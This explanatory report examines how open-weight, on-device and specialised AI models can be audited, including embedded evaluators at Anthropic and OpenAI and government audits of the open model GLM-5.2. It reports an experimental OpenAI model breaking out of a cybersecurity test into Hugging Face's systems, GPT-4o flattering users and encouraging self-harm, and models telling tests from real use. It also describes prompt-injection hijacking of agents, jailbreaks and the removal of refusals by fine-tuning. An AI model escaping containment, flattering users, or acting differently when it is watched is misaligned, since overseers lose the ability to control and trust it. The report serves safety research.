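# Decentralised AI models: how open, on-device and specialised systems affect auditing and safety

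## What decentralised AI models are and what is claimed for them

Decentralised AI is a loose term for many people and organisations holding, running and adapting AI models, instead of all relying on a few large general-purpose models owned by the companies that built them. The term usually covers three kinds of model: those whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download, those that run on a user's own phone or servers, and those that do one job, such as reading X-rays or screening job applications. Supporters say that outsiders can examine such models more easily and that more people gain power over AI. Critics reply that nobody can recall a downloadable model once criminals have it, and that a specialised system can discriminate as much as a general-purpose one.

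An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights or parameters, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. To train the model, the developer runs it on many examples and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve its output slightly. The trained weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and change it. Everyone else has to use it through a holder's app or API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights, so that others can use it only through the developer's service.

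Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. A law firm might fine-tune a general language model, called the base model, on its own contracts. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review whose advisers include nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than developing such a model, as CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, noted in an overview of the debate after a US executive order of October 2023. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can therefore fine-tune it without paying for its original development.

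### Three properties under one word

"Decentralised" conflates three properties of a model that vary independently: who holds the weights, where the model runs, and how broad its purpose is.

Apple's models show that a model can run on-device without being open. In June 2026 Apple announced two models that run on the user's own device, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion. To fit on a phone, the larger model is stored in flash and loads only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. Covebase's *Apple Foundation Models*, a directory entry from May 2026, lists the previous generation as proprietary and closed-weight, and Apple did not offer the new weights for download in its June announcement. The non-profit AI Forensics tested the on-device model for bias through the interface that Apple provides for app developers, as reported in The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated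 stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*.

Kimi K3 is the reverse case. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its weights in July 2026, and anyone may download them. But the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, over nine hundred times as many as Apple's smaller model, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used in AI data centres. Thunder Compute's *Kimi K3*, a cloud vendor's guide, estimates that the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory even when compressed. A university with a computing cluster can run the model. Most other users will use it through a company's API, much as they would a closed model, though they can choose among companies.

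Whether a model is specialised is independent of whether its weights are open and where it runs. A hospital may buy a tool that only predicts which patients will deteriorate overnight, while the vendor keeps the weights and runs the tool on its own servers. This tool is specialised but closed and remote, so it counts as decentralised only in that it is one of many small systems rather than part of one big one.

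"Decentralised" can also describe how people make or finance a model, which is a different subject. Some projects split the training of a single model across computers with many owners, and some use blockchains to coordinate or pay the participants. The finished weights may be open or closed.

### Open-weight and fully open

Models with public weights differ in what else their developers release, though the phrase "open source" tends to hide this. An open-weight model usually arrives as a finished file of numbers, without the data or code that produced it. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and documentation. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that without the code and data, nobody outside the company can rebuild the model from scratch.

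Bengio and colleagues rank ways of releasing a model on a seven-step scale from closed to open. At the first step, outsiders cannot interact with the model at all. At the second, people can use it only through a particular app, and at the third, they can use it through an API. At the fourth, customers can fine-tune the model through an API while the developer keeps the weights, as OpenAI allowed with GPT-5. The fifth step is the open-weight release, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The sixth adds data and code but restricts their use, as with BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, and the seventh removes those restrictions.

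Two organisations have tried to standardise what "open" means for AI models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, has published an Open Source AI Definition, and the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects, has published a Model Openness Framework. Both documents cover which components a developer releases and under what licence, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the 2026 framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models itself.

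Models that anyone can download may still carry licence conditions. The licence on the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets people use, modify and sell the model freely, with exceptions for large businesses. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group's revenue passes 20 million dollars in twelve months, and a product with more than 100 million monthly users must display the name "Kimi K3". The firms best placed to host the model for others therefore still need Moonshot's consent. Such terms may not stop people who mean harm. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

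Whether someone can misuse a model depends almost entirely on whether they have its weights, and little on its licence. For someone trying to find out why a model behaves as it does, missing training data can be the larger obstacle.

### The case for spreading models out

The argument for open models that bears most directly on safety is that outsiders can examine them. An external audit is an examination of a system by people who neither built it nor answer to its builder. The developer of a closed model decides how much auditors may see. Tse and colleagues argue that with an open model, researchers, regulators and civil-society groups can check the developer's claims against the model's behaviour, and can attack the model with the same tools that real attackers would use. Bengio and colleagues agree that having more people examine a model makes it more likely that someone will find a flaw,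 but add that this is not guaranteed.

Open models also help research. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, often needs the model's weights, which an API does not supply. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best of its day. Open models also help to fill a gap in access. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall (*China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, 2026) that some providers give special access to people who study cyber defence, but that academics who study attack find it much harder to get.

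Decentralised models also have benefits for their users. A clinic can run a model on its own premises and never send a patient's record to another company. People who speak a language with few written resources can fine-tune a model for it without waiting for a large developer to do it. Users also do not depend on one supplier's decisions. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with American commercial models, but their safety restrictions stopped them from analysing some of the malicious code. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

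Another claim for open models is that they spread power. CSET quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who held that a world where proprietary systems mediate what everyone reads is more dangerous than any misuse of open ones. It also quotes Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, who accused lobbyists for large companies of talking up the dangers to get rid of open competitors. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar point to Hall in September 2026 and questioned leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* (2026) reports that 25 companies, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed an open letter in July 2026 urging Congress not to restrict open models prematurely. Several of the most vocal supporters of openness have a commercial interest in it. NVIDIA, for example, makes the chips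 that people need to run the models they download. A signature from such a company is weak evidence that open models spread power, though the commercial interest does not make the argument wrong.

### The case against

Casper and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute and Hugging Face, set out the difficulties most fully. Their clearest example compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the old version. If gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month, had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

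A company that serves a model through an API can check who its customers are, watch for signs of abuse and close accounts. If it publishes the weights, it can't do this for people who run the model themselves.

Safeguards against harmful use come in two forms, and both are weaker when people can run and modify a model themselves. Some are filters that screen requests and answers, which a person running the model at home can leave out. Others are refusals that the developer has trained into the model, which a modest amount of fine-tuning can remove. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that have been fine-tuned to remove refusals. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless training data had this effect. Closed models differ only in degree, since users also trick them into giving harmful answers,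 and some of the experiments that removed safeguards used closed developers' own fine-tuning services.

The remaining complaint is about responsibility. One firm may train the base model, a second fine-tune it, a third host it and a fourth build it into a product, perhaps in four countries. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be held responsible if a model that others have modified hurts someone.

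Few critics of open release want to close every model. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in the passage that CSET quotes, warned only about some highly capable models that it expected in the near future, and acknowledged that open-sourcing had done more good than harm for most software. Özcan and colleagues propose release in tiers, with full openness only where a developer can show that the risks are manageable. Stoica objects that if comparable weights are already free elsewhere, restricting American developers will not keep them from malicious people. Whether he is right depends on the marginal risk of a release, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. That risk depends partly on the capability lag, the number of months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Bengio and colleagues see a difficulty in judging releases by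 marginal risk, because a series of releases that each add an acceptable amount can add up to a large increase.

Nearly all of these arguments, for and against, concern open weights and apply only partly to other decentralised AI. Privacy depends on where the model runs, so an iPhone owner has it with closed weights, while a company that sends its documents to a hosted copy of the open-weight model Kimi K3 does not. Developers lose the ability to recall a model only when its weights become public; Apple can replace its on-device models in a software update. Even independence from a single supplier has limits, because products with different owners may share the faults of the same open base model.

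### The argument for narrow systems

A separate argument for specialised systems applies regardless of who holds the weights. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make it in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), a critique of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to do any intellectual task. They trace the ideals behind that effort to the twentieth-century eugenics movement and argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. They urge researchers to work instead on defined tasks for which safety protocols can be developed.

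The engineering reason for the advice is that a system with one stated task is easier to test. A tester can write down the inputs it should expect, what a correct output looks like and how many errors are tolerable, then measure the system against that list, which nobody can write for a system that is supposed to do everything.

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had reached a similar recommendation from a very different starting point. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts that AI may come to exceed human ability in every area, but expects it to do so as a large collection of services, including services that develop new services, rather than as one agent with its own goals. For example, a system could translate better than any human and do nothing else. In slides from the same year, Drexler (2019) contrasts the two designs. Designers of a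 general agent judge its actions by a single measure of how good the world is, and the agent tends by default to seek resources and autonomy. A service aims to complete its task. Stronger optimisation makes the agent more powerful and general but makes the service more focused.

In the same report, Drexler says that services would ease the problem of controlling AGI but not solve it, and that they bring "ample risks", including help for bad actors and for anyone who still sets out to build a dangerous agent. Two further doubts apply to the systems now in use. First, many specialised products are adapted general models, so the specification describes the product while the underlying model can do much more. Drexler would answer that a system with wide knowledge can still have a narrow task, which is plausible as long as nobody can bypass the product and use the model directly. Second, a defined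 task makes testing possible, but someone still has to choose the right test. An employer can specify "predict which applicants our managers would have hired" and test the system against past decisions. If the managers were prejudiced, a high score will measure how well the system has learned their prejudice.

The claims on both sides depend on four questions that evidence can answer. The first, on auditability, is whether outsiders can learn more about an open, on-device or specialised system than about a closed general one, and whether they learn enough to catch serious faults. The second, on concentration, is whether control of AI has spread or has passed to whoever makes the chips, hosts the largest models and trains the base models that others adapt. The third, on misuse, is how much harm open releases make possible beyond what people could already do without them. The fourth, on bias,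 is whether specialised systems make fairer decisions than the ones they learned from.

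## What an outside auditor can inspect in each kind of system

Before testing anything, auditors list the parts of the system (the model, its weights, its training data, the instructions and filters around it, and the records of its use), find out who holds each one, and ask on what terms an outsider may see it. The access they get limits what they can conclude. For example, an auditor who can only submit applications to a hiring tool may discover that it ranks women lower, but will not learn whether the cause is the base model, the fine-tuning data or a rule the employer added.

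*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides auditors' access into three kinds. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity as it runs. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about the system's development and use, including training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Most audits of leading models at the time relied on black-box access alone. The paper concludes that the other two kinds allow much closer scrutiny, and that auditors should always disclose which access they had.

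### What each kind of access can answer

With only black-box access, an auditor can measure how a system behaves on chosen inputs. To test the hiring tool, an auditor can submit a thousand applications twice, changing only the applicant's name. A consistent gap between the two sets of scores is solid evidence of a fault.

It is much harder to show that a fault is absent. A language model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, so a clean result is weak evidence about inputs unlike those tested. A black-box tester also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter in front of it, and the difference matters if an attacker can get round the filter. The tester can't rely on the chatbot to explain which it was, because a model's account of its own behaviour may be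 wrong. Another difficulty has grown since the 2024 paper. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

White-box access lets an auditor search for failures more systematically. The auditor can calculate how changing each word of a prompt would alter the chance of a harmful answer, make the most effective change, and repeat until the harmful answer appears. Brief fine-tuning can show whether a model is capable of dangerous tasks that it refuses to do. The auditor can also check the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test, since those signs may not appear in its answers.

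These methods are still immature, and when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. They also need expensive hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that loading Llama 3.1 405B in compressed form takes at least 405 gigabytes of memory, on chips that cost about 200,000 dollars. Fully fine-tuning it takes 3.25 terabytes, eight times as much. Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model from Meta with about a seventh as many parameters as Kimi K3. Auditors can rent the chips or use lighter kinds of fine-tuning, but a small charity may still lack the means to inspect a model it has the right to inspect.

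None of these methods requires the public to have the weights. A developer can run the auditor's code on its own servers or bring the auditor into its offices, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal precautions for doing this without leaks. A developer can also give an auditor partial access. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version alongside the final one and let METR read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR saw far more than an ordinary customer does, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

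Some questions concern things outside the model. With the training data, an auditor can check whether the model had already seen the answers to a test, whether it learned from private documents, and where a bias may have come from. Documentation gives the auditor the developer's claims to check, but it often lacks detail. In their 2026 paper on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues found it hard to compare developers' attempts to filter dangerous material out of training data, partly because model documentation often omits how much the developer removed.

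The system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds before the user's message, can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. So can the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has said that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An auditor who tests the model without them may therefore misjudge the product. Usage logs show what people ask for and how often the system fails them, and incident records show which failures the company already knew about.

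### Four systems compared

The table sets out what an outsider can normally get without help from a court or regulator.

| System | Inputs and outputs | Weights and internal activity | Training data and documentation | System prompts, filters and settings | Usage logs and incident records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model behind an API | Anyone with an account, on the developer's terms | Only by agreement | Whatever the developer publishes; more by agreement | Only by agreement, unless the developer publishes them | Developer holds them; only by agreement |
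| Open-weight model | Anyone with the hardware, or through a hosting company | Anyone with the hardware | Usually a technical report without the data | Vary between deployers, who may keep them private | No complete record; each hosting company has its own |
| Closed on-device model | Anyone with the device, through the maker's apps and interfaces | Not offered, although the file is on the device | Whatever the maker publishes | Mostly by agreement; some may be readable on the device | May stay on users' devices; the maker may hold some |
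| Specialised system sold by a vendor | Through the vendor or a customer; a person it judges may see one decision | Only by agreement with the vendor | Vendor holds them; the customer may have supplied some data | Vendor and customer each control some | Customer usually holds the decisions and their outcomes |

Open weights give an auditor complete access to the model but reveal very little about its history or use. If the model recites what looks like a private letter, the auditor cannot search the training data for it, or find out how many people have asked the model for help with fraud. Hugging Face can count downloads, but the count doesn't show what people did with the file.

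Open weights let auditors work independently of the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's past assessments. The entries for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open-weight models in 2025 are marked "No company involvement", while those for models from OpenAI and Anthropic are marked as partnerships. METR did not need anyone's permission to test the open models. Local copies also stay the same, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, whereas a company can replace the model behind its API between tests.

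For a specialised system, records of what happened in use (the last column of the table) may matter more than the weights. To judge a tool that predicts which patients will deteriorate overnight, an auditor needs to know which patients did deteriorate, how staff responded to the warnings and whether errors affected some groups more than others. Even if the vendor published the weights, the auditor would still have to ask the hospital for those records.

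### Fully open models and transparency scores

Fully open models let an auditor inspect the training data, which open weights alone do not. In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released Olmo 3 with its training data, its code and intermediate versions saved during training. The institute's OlmoTrace tool finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training documents. An auditor can use it to see whether the model may have copied a false statement from a particular web page. Outsiders cannot run this check on a closed model or on Kimi K3.

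Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025, comes with its training code, intermediate versions and the scripts that prepared its data. Its developers say they respected website owners' requests to stay out of AI training, including requests made after the pages had been collected. Outsiders can use the scripts to check how they did this.

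The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and the largest Apertus model has 70 billion. Kimi K3 has forty times as many as that Apertus model. Researchers can use the smaller models to study how training data shapes behaviour, but they cannot assume that a finding applies to a model the size of Kimi K3, especially if it concerns dangerous abilities that the smaller models lack. Full openness also doesn't produce usage logs, because people who download Olmo leave no more trace of what they do with it than people who download any other model.

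Disclosure varies widely even among developers that publish their weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about building, testing and distributing their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, came first with 95. But DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the best-known developers of open-weight models, scored only 32, 31 and 26. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose leading models are closed, scored 46, 41 and 35. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

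The index measures what companies disclose, which is less than an auditor needs. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, one of the index's company files, gives OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquires data. OpenAI had said only that o3 and o4-mini learned from public internet data, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Anthropic went further by describing how its web crawler identifies itself and follows website owners' instructions. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company also uses licensed data, data from its own products and human annotators, and data it generates internally. An auditor can't search Anthropic's data to check this account, but can search Olmo's.

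### Evaluators inside closed laboratories

In the autumn of 2026, two closed developers gave outsiders access to material that nobody can download, although some supporters of open models say that only openness permits deep audits.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR staff "employee-like access". EconoTimes reported that six of them work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. By the announcement, METR staff had been at the company for two months, studying how fast it was improving its models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal figures on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

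This access can reveal differences between a company's public and private reports that no examination of weights could show. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the same report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. From other figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning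 threshold.

The public, however, has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides which items fall into them. Bot Mutiny reported that in the study of Anthropic's pace, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR may disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depend on them. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly how much it matters, but they can't weigh it themselves.

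Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make claims precise enough for an auditor simply to confirm or refute. On this view, other researchers need to see the evidence to work out what a good audit would look like. Anthropic answers that some of the information could help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. Both concerns are reasonable, but the company under review also decides how they apply.

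OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that METR will sample saved versions of the model and OpenAI's monitoring records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that a team of six will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' controls.

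Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as to transcripts from earlier training runs and some of the company's private safety tests. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and it is not allowed to publish anything about the internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

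Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements and the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements fall short of this promise. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Both companies choose their own auditors. METR and Transluce accept no payment from the companies they assess, although they do accept free computing. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm that will also place evaluators inside the company, but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Even an unpaid auditor has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that can decline to invite it back. There is no public sign that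 this has softened a finding, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that it hasn't.

Embedded evaluators therefore see models before release, training as it happens, internal records, and the employees who made the decisions, which people with open weights do not. They can learn more about how a company behaves than anyone could from downloaded weights, but their work is much harder for others to repeat. A laboratory that doubts a published test of DeepSeek's weights can obtain the same file and, if it can afford the chips, run the test again. It would need Anthropic's permission to recheck METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress from the same evidence.

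## Auditing an open-weight model

The Chinese company Z.ai publicly released the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, completed an audit of the model on 8 July and published it on 17 July, a month after the weights were released (CAISI, 2026). President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models.

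CAISI has a stake in the results of its evaluations. When it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the US commerce secretary took it as clear proof that "American AI dominates". Sceptics can rerun the tests CAISI has made public. Several others are private, which helps to keep the answers out of training data but stops outsiders from repeating them.

### Setting up the model

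According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, rather than using Z.ai's API or another company's hosted copy. It warns that tests through those services might give different results, especially for safeguards.

CAISI then had to choose a numerical precision for the weights. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.2-FP8*, the download page for a compressed version. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, and rounding them to 8 bits halves that. Rounding, or quantisation, can make a model slightly less accurate. CAISI used the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to be serving it to its own customers. CAISI did not test versions with the weights rounded further, which someone might use to fit the model on cheaper hardware.

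CAISI first repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores: GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. It reproduced Z.ai's results. Much lower scores would probably have meant a mistake in the setup or damage from the rounding.

Small details of a test setup can affect scores considerably. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without that prompt, so an auditor who did not know about it would have underrated the model. Matching scores on short questions also gives less assurance about long tasks, in which the model works through a harness. CAISI notes that its scores on one programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harnesses and the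 amount of text it lets models produce.

### Testing capability and the developer's claims

The table gives some of CAISI's results, in per cent, beside those of two closed American models.

| Test | Task | Size | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser | 41 flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 285 puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
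| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another programming language | Unpublished | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in public software | 489 faults | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 58 problems | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks, with ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, if coding includes cybersecurity. But CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models in Z.ai's comparison.

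The choice of test may explain the disagreement. SWE-bench Verified uses bugs from public software projects, and their solutions may be in a model's training data. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on that test and by 36 on PortBench, whose problems are private. Either leaked answers or a real weakness at the kind of work PortBench requires would produce this pattern, and an auditor without the training data can't easily tell the two apart. In either case, a buyer with private code to maintain should give more weight to the PortBench result.

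To compare models across many tests, CAISI borrowed a method used to score human exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. On the scale in CAISI's charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points better than that one would succeed at the same task ten times in eleven. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cybersecurity on this scale.

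A single ability score hides any differences between kinds of task. Two other auditors found such differences in GLM-5.2. Irregular, an AI security firm, also ran the model on its own machines. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the model showed about as much technical depth on short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. But it did worse than both on multi-stage attacks, completing none of them. It often managed the early steps but failed to carry the attack through to the end.

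The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and several simulated network attacks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, since it has fewer such tests, and the networks lacked active defenders.

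Three auditors using different tests therefore agreed on roughly how good the model was at hacking, so CAISI's score is unlikely to reflect bias or a faulty setup. Such checks can also be cheap. AISI estimates that one run on a simulated network costs about $46 at Z.ai's advertised prices, so the ten runs it averaged would cost under $500.

### Testing resistance to hijacking

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can hijack one by hiding instructions in something it will read, such as a calendar invitation that tells it to forward the user's passwords. CAISI tested this in a simulated workspace, hiding instructions for four malicious tasks in emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination of task and location, it first tried 31 published attacks on the model, then used the one that worked best in the final test. None of these attacks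 hijacked GLM-5.2.

A developer can train a model to resist published attacks, so CAISI also used software that keeps revising an attack against a specific model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so it provides weak support for a general ranking.

Even so, the result is much better than DeepSeek's in 2025, when CAISI found that agents built on the company's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as those built on leading American models. Open-weight models therefore do not seem to be inherently weak at resisting hijacking.

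### Testing safeguards, and why two audits disagreed

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an obviously malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The jailbreak also tended to make the answers less detailed, so it was of little use to an attacker even when the model complied.

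CAISI then gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, allowing up to 300 messages for each. In each task, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 never refused. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI graded those answers for compliance and detail, but not for accuracy, so the biology result is only weak evidence of how much the model would help.

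SaferAI, a non-profit, tested the same model, GLM-5.2, in August 2026 through the public API and without Z.ai's cooperation. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. The article also says that Z.ai published no safety framework for the model, although the company had helped write a general one for open-weight developers.

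SaferAI's result sounds harsher than CAISI's but largely agrees with CAISI's ExploitBench result. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on whether a request states a harmful purpose than on the task itself. The model is likely to refuse a request for help breaking into a company's network, but it complies when asked to turn a known flaw into a working attack with no reason given. Security researchers make such requests for good reasons, and criminals can leave out their motives, so tasks without a stated purpose are more informative for judging misuse.

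The difference in access does not explain why SaferAI saw no refusals. A hosted service can have filters that a bare copy of the model lacks, so SaferAI should, if anything, have seen more refusals than CAISI. Its result suggests that any filters on the service did not catch this kind of task.

Limited access to closed models made it harder to compare them with GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, so SaferAI had no complete score to compare with GLM-5.2's. CAISI avoided this problem in its capability tests by using non-public versions of three closed American models with the surrounding filters switched off. An independent auditor can measure an open model's abilities without help, but may need a closed model's developer to help establish how far ahead that model is.

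For its safeguard tests, CAISI switched those filters back on, but it ran the Chinese models without filters. Testing them this way fairly represents what someone gets by downloading the weights. It may understate the safeguards on Z.ai's own hosted service, which CAISI did not test.

### How much ten tasks can prove

CAISI saw no refusals in ten exploit tasks, but this does not show that the model never refuses such work. Suppose it refuses a fraction r of all tasks of this kind. The chance of seeing no refusals in n tasks, chosen at random, is (1 − r)^n. The largest r that would still give this result at least 5 per cent of the time is

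r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten tasks, r is about 0.26, so the true refusal rate could be as high as about 26 per cent, using a one-sided 95 per cent bound. The bound shrinks slowly as the test grows. Running 100 tasks without a refusal would lower it to 3 per cent, and getting it below 1 per cent would take 299 such tasks.

The formula also assumes that the ten tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter. They all concern flaws in V8, so they are at best a sample of attacks on one piece of software. The model might behave differently if asked to attack a power station, and no calculation from these ten tasks can show whether it would.

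The uncertainty matters less than it seems for judging misuse, because a user can repeat a refused request. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. If a model had an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing each attempt, it would still comply at least once in five attempts about two-thirds of the time.

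The same arithmetic is more worrying when the result looks good. If a model resists hijacking in all 100 random trials, attackers' true success rate could still be 3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who sends the same trap to 10,000 agents would hijack about 300 of them.

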